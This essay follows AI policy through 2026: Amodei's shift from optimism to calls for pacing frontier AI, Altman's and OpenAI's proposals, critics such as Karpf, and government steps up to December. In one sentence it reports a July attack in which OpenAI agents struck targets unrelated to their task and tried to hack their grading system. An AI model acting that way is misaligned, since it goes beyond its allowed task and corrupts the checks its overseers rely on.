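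Putting readers into the story also seems to work, at least sometimes. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers built an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives under different policies. They compared it with an expert's written scenario and with using the system to write about something unrelated. In the satellite cybersecurity experiment (894 participants), the system moved policy attitudes by 0.54 and 0.67 standard deviations relative to the two comparisons, which are large effects for a writing exercise. In the science funding experiment (1,007 participants), the effects were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the smaller one could have been due to chance.

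Familiar detail can make a distant future feel close, even to people who dislike AI, but it could do so whether the forecast is right or wrong.

### What a company gains

An AI company gains if people expect large benefits and little upheaval. Investors and customers want the benefits, and voters who expect to keep their jobs have less reason to demand strict rules. Mowshowitz interprets much of Altman's essay as, in effect, "don't regulate me". In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, less keen on regulation and more willing to subsidise the adoption of AI. An AI company would want these reactions, though the experiment was about the environment, not jobs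 or families.

The fact that a company benefits from a forecast doesn't show that its chief executive wrote it for that reason. Better evidence would be a draft from which someone had cut predictions of upheaval because of how regulators might react. It would also be evidence if executives expected much more disruption in private than in print, or if their forecasts became calmer whenever a legislature was considering a bill.

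The critics haven't produced anything like this. The nearest thing is a complaint in the LessWrong discussion that in 2024 the word "extinction" appeared nowhere on Anthropic's website or Amodei's, although Amodei had published a long essay on the benefits. Another commenter replied that Amodei had discussed existential risk in written testimony to Congress and signed a public statement about it. The Anthropic employee, who is not a neutral source, said that nothing they had seen inside the company conflicted with the essay.

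The same executives have also published alarming forecasts, which is some evidence against this motive. Besides warning of 20% unemployment, Amodei wrote a long essay about AI's dangers in January 2026, which an executive who only wanted to keep people calm would not have written. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described him as deeply worried that governments, technology companies and the public were underestimating what could go wrong.

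A cynic can reply that alarm is good for business too. An employer who hears that a product could replace a fifth of the workforce may want to buy it, and talk of a distant catastrophe may distract people from the harm AI does now. The claim about distraction looks wrong, because Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that people stayed concerned about present harms even after reading apocalyptic warnings. The claim about advertising is harder to test. But if calm and frightening essays both count as proof of self-interest, no essay could count against the accusation, and it can't help anyone decide whether a particular essay is right.

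Self-interest could also influence a writer without any dishonesty. People who think AI will wreck society are less likely to found AI companies, so those who do will tend to be sincerely hopeful. Amodei seems aware of the danger, since he writes that companies praising AI can sound like propagandists and that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book". He may be more careful as a result, though he is still not an independent observer.

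### Wells's rule

The novelist H. G. Wells gave a literary reason for familiar settings. In a preface to a 1934 collection of his novels, he advised writers of fantasy to allow themselves one impossible thing and "keep everything else human and real", because a second would make the first look silly. *The Time Machine*, for example, begins among comfortable, upper-class Victorians.

Powerful AI works quite well as the one big assumption in Amodei's essay, and a reader who has accepted it may not want to accept a new kind of marriage as well. But Wells also asked for "a rigorous adherence to the hypothesis", so a writer has to work out the consequences of the impossible thing. In *The Invisible Man*, Griffin can make his body invisible but not his clothes, so he has to go naked in an English winter. He avoids snow, because it would settle on him and expose him, but his muddy footprints give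 him away. A story in which people live to 150 and nobody's marriage or inheritance changes breaks Wells's rule.

Wells meant the rule for fantasies, not forecasts. In the same preface, which the science fiction publisher Baen quotes, he contrasted his own novels with those of Jules Verne, which dealt with "actual possibilities of invention and discovery". His forecasts in *Anticipations* (1901) included social change. He foresaw that trains and cars would spread people into suburbs and that sexual morals would loosen. He was less accurate about some of the machines, expecting no successful aircraft before 1950 and submarines that would only suffocate their crews. These few examples prove little, but they suggest that assuming society will stay the same is not always safer.

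### Holding society fixed on purpose

Researchers often hold most things fixed to see what one change does. Every year, the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress on spending, publishes a main projection that assumes current laws will stay as they are, even when nobody expects them to. In early 2012, the office had to assume that large tax cuts would expire at the end of the year. It presented the projection as a benchmark instead of a forecast and published an alternative in which most of the cuts continued. In January 2013, Congress made most of them permanent.

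A writer could keep society fixed to isolate the effects of a technology. For example, someone who wants to know what cures alone would do to Social Security can keep the retirement age at 67 and let people live to 150. People would then work far too few years to pay for their retirement. This calculation is useful because it shows that the retirement age can't stay at 67, but it would be a mistake to read it as a forecast that the age will stay there.

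Amodei openly holds some things fixed. He sets aside the question of when powerful AI will arrive and specifies what it can do. But he doesn't say that he is holding society fixed, and he describes his claims as predictions that he means "earnestly and sincerely". He hopes they will "capture the flavor of what will happen", even if most of the details are wrong. He never calls the familiar parts a benchmark, so it would be generous to treat them as one.

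An author may also leave political questions open because citizens should answer them. Altman writes that people should have a lot of freedom in using AI "within broad bounds society has to decide on". Amodei thinks it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own. Few people would want the head of an AI company to redesign marriage law. Mowshowitz adds a practical reason for not naming policies early, which is that many of them require giving up something people hold sacred, and anyone who picks a side before they have to will be attacked. He still complains that Altman calls for a conversation about those bounds but leaves other people to start it.

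A writer can leave a decision to voters and still tell them it is coming. An essay could explain, without recommending either option, that longer lives will force a country to choose between much later retirement and much higher taxes. Hearing this ten years early would not harm voters.

### Why motives don't settle the question

A motive for making a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Drug companies profit when a drug works, and many of their drugs do work. Regulators ask for trials because a company would be just as keen to sell a drug that didn't work. Similarly, Amodei and Altman may be right that society will change gradually, but their saying so is little evidence for it, since they had other reasons to say it.

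Parts of the optimistic essays' picture have independent support. Economic historians measured how slowly factories adopted electricity long before companies were selling AI. Amodei offers no such support in his essay for the claim that his pace of change is close to what society can absorb, and that claim makes a decade with little social upheaval sound like a forecast.

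## Proposals of 2026 to speed up government or slow down AI

In 2024 Amodei thought the compressed century would move at about the fastest pace society could absorb without extreme turbulence. During 2026 he came to think that politics was too slow for AI, and then that AI was improving too fast for anyone to make it safe. He asked governments to act on both problems.

A government facing a speed mismatch can make its institutions faster, slow the technology down, or accept the gap and limit the damage, for example by supporting people who lose their jobs. In theory, faster law and slower technology narrow the gap equally well. If technology advances at ten times its usual speed, a law that takes three years to make arrives after thirty years' worth of ordinary progress. Halving either the time it takes to make the law or the speed of the technology reduces that to fifteen years' worth. But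 a hurried parliament hears fewer objections, while slower research means that some patients die before their cure arrives.

### January: problems that "come at us fast"

Amodei wrote *The Adolescence of Technology* as a darker companion to his 2024 essay. He still expected a century of scientific and economic progress within a decade, but warned that the resulting problems "may come at us fast". Scientists might raise human intelligence but unintentionally make people less stable or hungrier for power. An AI might invent a religion and convert millions. People might let an AI tell them what to do and say all day, and live well but have no freedom.

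These worries are a change from 2024, when he wrote about control over body and mind mostly as a benefit. He offers few remedies, but hopes that people can use trustworthy AI to foresee and prevent such problems. That means accepting that politics lags behind technology and relying on technology to close the gap later.

He also became more worried about work. In 2024 he expected comparative advantage to keep people employed for a while. In January he bet "pretty strongly" against the labour market recovering as it had from earlier inventions, because AI would be good at both the new jobs and the old ones. He had predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, a range he said allowed for firms that are slow to adopt it. But he wrote that slow adoption would "merely buy us time", because start-ups would help the old firms adopt AI or, failing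 that, replace them.

Whether that time is enough depends on when lawmakers start. Suppose AI can do a certain job in 2027 and most employers adopt it by 2032. A law that takes three years arrives in time if Congress starts in 2028, but not if it waits until 2031, when the layoffs are obvious.

Amodei asked governments for fairly little at this stage. He wanted limited rules that did as little collateral damage as possible, and taxes to spread the gains. He called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would build the technology almost as quickly, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought AI could be slowed slightly at most, if democracies denied chips to autocracies for a few years and used the lead to build AI more carefully.

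### June: Treebeard and an aviation regulator

By June, when Amodei compared politics to Treebeard in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted binding rules. He explained that Anthropic had held back from seeking them earlier because of the Collingridge dilemma. In 2023 and 2024 it expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know how, so an early law might have burdened companies without making anyone safer. It therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make companies more open about their safety practices. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. Amodei now thought governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

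He proposed that independent testers examine every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, within limits meant to prevent political favouritism. He cited the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, as an example.

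The comparison with the FAA explains the power he wants a regulator to have, but it also suggests that the regulator would be too slow. The FAA typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, while AI companies release new models every few months. At that pace, an AI regulator would still be examining the first model when its tenth successor was ready. To keep up, it would have to decide within weeks, which is possible for standard tests but much harder for a disputed judgement about whether people could lose control of a system.

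Amodei proposed wage insurance, which partly compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. If it covered half the loss, someone whose salary fell from $60,000 to $40,000 a year would receive $10,000. He also suggested tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, much of the workforce would need long-term income support, which he would fund by taxing the relevant companies or capital gains. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's economic framework also included capital accounts and a larger safety net.

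In 2024 he had left the political response to work without wages mostly open. He now named the laws he wanted and called for government to regulate AI sooner and to approve AI's inventions, such as drugs, more quickly. But he still expected familiar institutions to do this, with Congress passing the laws, a body like the FAA running the tests, and the tax system paying for the support. Those institutions would first have to act much faster than he says they do before his proposals could save them from being overwhelmed.

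### OpenAI and the social contract

*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which OpenAI published in April, proposed measures including a public wealth fund, trials of a shorter working week without a pay cut, and benefits that expand automatically when job losses pass a set level. Automatic benefits are a clever answer to slow legislation because Congress can debate them before an emergency and doesn't have to vote again during it. Since 1970, the United States has had a small version that extends unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment. It wasn't enough in recent recessions, so Congress still had to pass extra help. Setting the trigger for a kind of job loss that has never happened before would be even harder.

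Altman called at the same time for a new social contract on the scale of the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression. His view had changed mainly on timing. In June 2025 he had expected the social contract to change gradually and to look very different only after a few decades.

The New Deal is a mixed precedent. Congress passed emergency laws on banks, farms and relief within about a hundred days of Roosevelt taking office in March 1933. But it didn't create Social Security until August 1935, and the first monthly pensions went out in January 1940, more than ten years after the stock market crash and longer than Amodei's compressed century would take.

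In August, OpenAI started a blog for its new Strategic Futures team. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) writes that the team is asking how to restructure free society so that people keep their rights and agency once AI transforms it. He writes for himself, and the blog carries a notice that its posts are not OpenAI's positions. Like Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Ball fears that a state could stop bargaining with its people once it no longer needed them as soldiers, officials or taxpayers.

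Ball wants powerful groups to check each other, as the American founders did. He doesn't want to spread power as widely as possible, because a world in which anyone could easily harm millions would be badly balanced too. He also expects AI to change the structure of firms as deeply as the railways did when they gave rise to the modern managerial corporation.

This differs greatly from the older picture of families and lakes. Ball keeps one part of that picture, that human institutions should keep directing the world, but he accepts that they may have to evolve in ways that "may seem alien to us today". He gives no timetable and doesn't yet say what the new institutions would be, so his essay is a research programme. It does show that someone at OpenAI thinks society's present form needs a defence and can't be assumed.

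### September: "We must slow the pace"

In September Amodei reversed his view on slowing down AI. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, set the new essay beside the January one, in which Amodei had called slowing fundamentally impossible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been improving drastically faster, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. July's attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. In that attack, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

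His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Embedded evaluators: each leading company gives outside experts lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law would otherwise make such agreements difficult.
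- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

Amodei still opposed a halt. He thought the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of that time. He believed they could learn far more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. It would also give the public more time to discuss how to use AI.

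A year or two would be enough time to pass a narrow and popular law like the EU's ban on nudification apps, which took ten and a half months, but not one like the AI Act, which took more than three years to enter into force. Governments might be able to write rules for testing AI in that time, but they could hardly rebuild pensions and taxes as well.

The September essay also treats the pace of AI itself as a choice, whereas in 2024 Amodei expected biology and human constraints to largely determine the pace of the compressed century. This change answers the complaint that a tame decade would require someone to keep it tame. He still hopes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He is also still impatient for a personal reason, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

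### November: five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for the companies building the most advanced models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five principles:

- Risk assessment: companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
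- Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and the government can block training and internal use as well as release.
- Embedded evaluators: the law requires the access that Anthropic had already offered voluntarily.
- A speed limit on self-improvement: a company has to wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- Pacing the frontier: the law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

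Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, describes the last principle, under which the law would block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

In June, Amodei mainly called for powers to stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. In November, he called for powers over what companies do with models before release, because that is when one model helps build the next. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

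Anthropic adopted a weaker speed limit immediately. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wants the legal wait to be 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company finishes such a model every 90 days and can do nothing towards the next one during the wait. A 14-day wait lengthens each cycle to 104 days and slows progress by about 13%. A 60-day wait slows it by 40%, and a 90-day wait halves it. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Even if the 90-day wait also halved the speed of invention, a tenfold speed-up would only fall to fivefold.

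Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. According to Parekh, the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and was moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work.

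### Who benefits, and who should decide

The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but doesn't trust the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that each of the September proposals benefits Anthropic, which he says wants the government to impose its existing practices on its rivals. He also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading in November.

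Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earns a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and one who earns as much will probably depend on money from people invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, which collapsed in 2001.

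Karpf is less fair when he claims that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. The September essay already called on governments to make the other companies accept evaluators. In November Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one defecting company can endanger everyone. A legal requirement would address the comparison with banks, but it would address the question about salaries only if the government also paid the evaluators well.

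The charge of self-interest is harder to settle for the speed limit. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay Anthropic longer than the 14 days it has chosen, which counts against the idea that it wants only rules it already follows. But a wait that binds everyone also tends to keep companies in their current order, and Karpf considered Anthropic the company in front. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the November announcement, which suggests investors didn't mind, though shares move for many reasons.

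Other critics think the political problem is something other than AI's speed. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more with its existing powers to hold AI companies liable for harm. If she is right, part of the delay comes from officials choosing not to act, which slower AI wouldn't change. Ball's concern would also remain, since a government that no longer needed its citizens could neglect them just as easily in 2045 as in 2035, although a later date would give people longer to build protections. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would rather work on making institutions change faster, since they expect AI's effects on society to take a long time anyway.

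### Whether anyone can afford to slow down

Parekh reports that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the September essay within hours, that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented, and that Washington then called it a hoax. After the November essay, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic. This seems to describe the White House better than Amodei's competitors.

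Opponents of slowing AI have a serious case, because delay could lead to preventable deaths. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year worldwide. If slower AI delayed a treatment that could prevent a tenth of these deaths, about a million more people would die for each year of delay. Anyone who believes Amodei's forecast of cures should take this figure seriously. Amodei does, but he thinks the risk of a catastrophe outweighs it, although nobody can measure that risk nearly as well as deaths from cancer.

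The other argument is about China, and Amodei made it himself in January. Parekh reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He wants an extra year or two, but if American companies alone gave up a year, they would lose most or all of their lead. He therefore proposes to slow China as well, by blocking its access to chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign data centres, and by preventing theft of the models. Stanton quotes him as saying that this combination offers "the best of both worlds", which it could if the controls widened the lead by many months. But the controls also give China's government less reason to trust the United States, and the third step of the September plan depends on some trust.

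The plan to slow AI therefore requires unusually fast politics. Within a year or two, Congress would have to regulate, the government would have to enforce export controls better, and two rival powers would have to agree on limits.

### What governments had done by December

The US government did act several times in 2026, often within weeks. On 5 May it announced that it would test new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). The administration had previously left the companies alone. It saved time by renegotiating agreements the Biden administration had made.

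In early June President Trump ordered officials to write a framework by 1 August for voluntary reviews of advanced models. An official told Semafor that they finished on time (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*), but the White House wouldn't say whether it would publish the framework, so companies that hadn't attended a briefing might have to decide whether to join without being able to read it.

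On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed it but stressed that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

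Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Census Bureau changed its business survey within three weeks, so parts of the government can move quickly when an order is simple.

Diplomacy between the US and China also moved quickly, at least on paper. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote. Axios reported that they had also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The visit came about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas the US and the Soviet Union took eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis to agree on their hotline. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions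 made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, but neither government had agreed to build AI more slowly.

| Step | How long it took | Legal duties for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for reviewing models | Under two months from Trump's order | None |
| White House accord | 17 days from Amodei's September essay | None |
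| Steps towards a hotline with China | About two months from the Hugging Face attack | None |
| Federal law on the safety of frontier AI | Not passed after more than three years | None so far |

The starting points in the table are rough, and the hotline may have had little to do with Hugging Face. The count for the law starts in July 2023, when Amodei testified to a Senate committee. A president or a company could take each of the quick steps without a vote, and none of them forces a company to do anything. American states have acted faster than Congress. California's law on frontier AI took about nine months from the first bill to the governor's signature in September 2025, although the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. Partly because states have been faster, Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz reports, so that states can go further.

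Congress could begin to act on AI in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said AI would be a top priority. The experts who spoke to Stanton disagreed about what would follow. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might cooperate. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected Trump to veto whatever passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, and without that a binding law might have to wait for a new president in January 2029. Amodei estimated in June 2026 that powerful AI could arrive before then.
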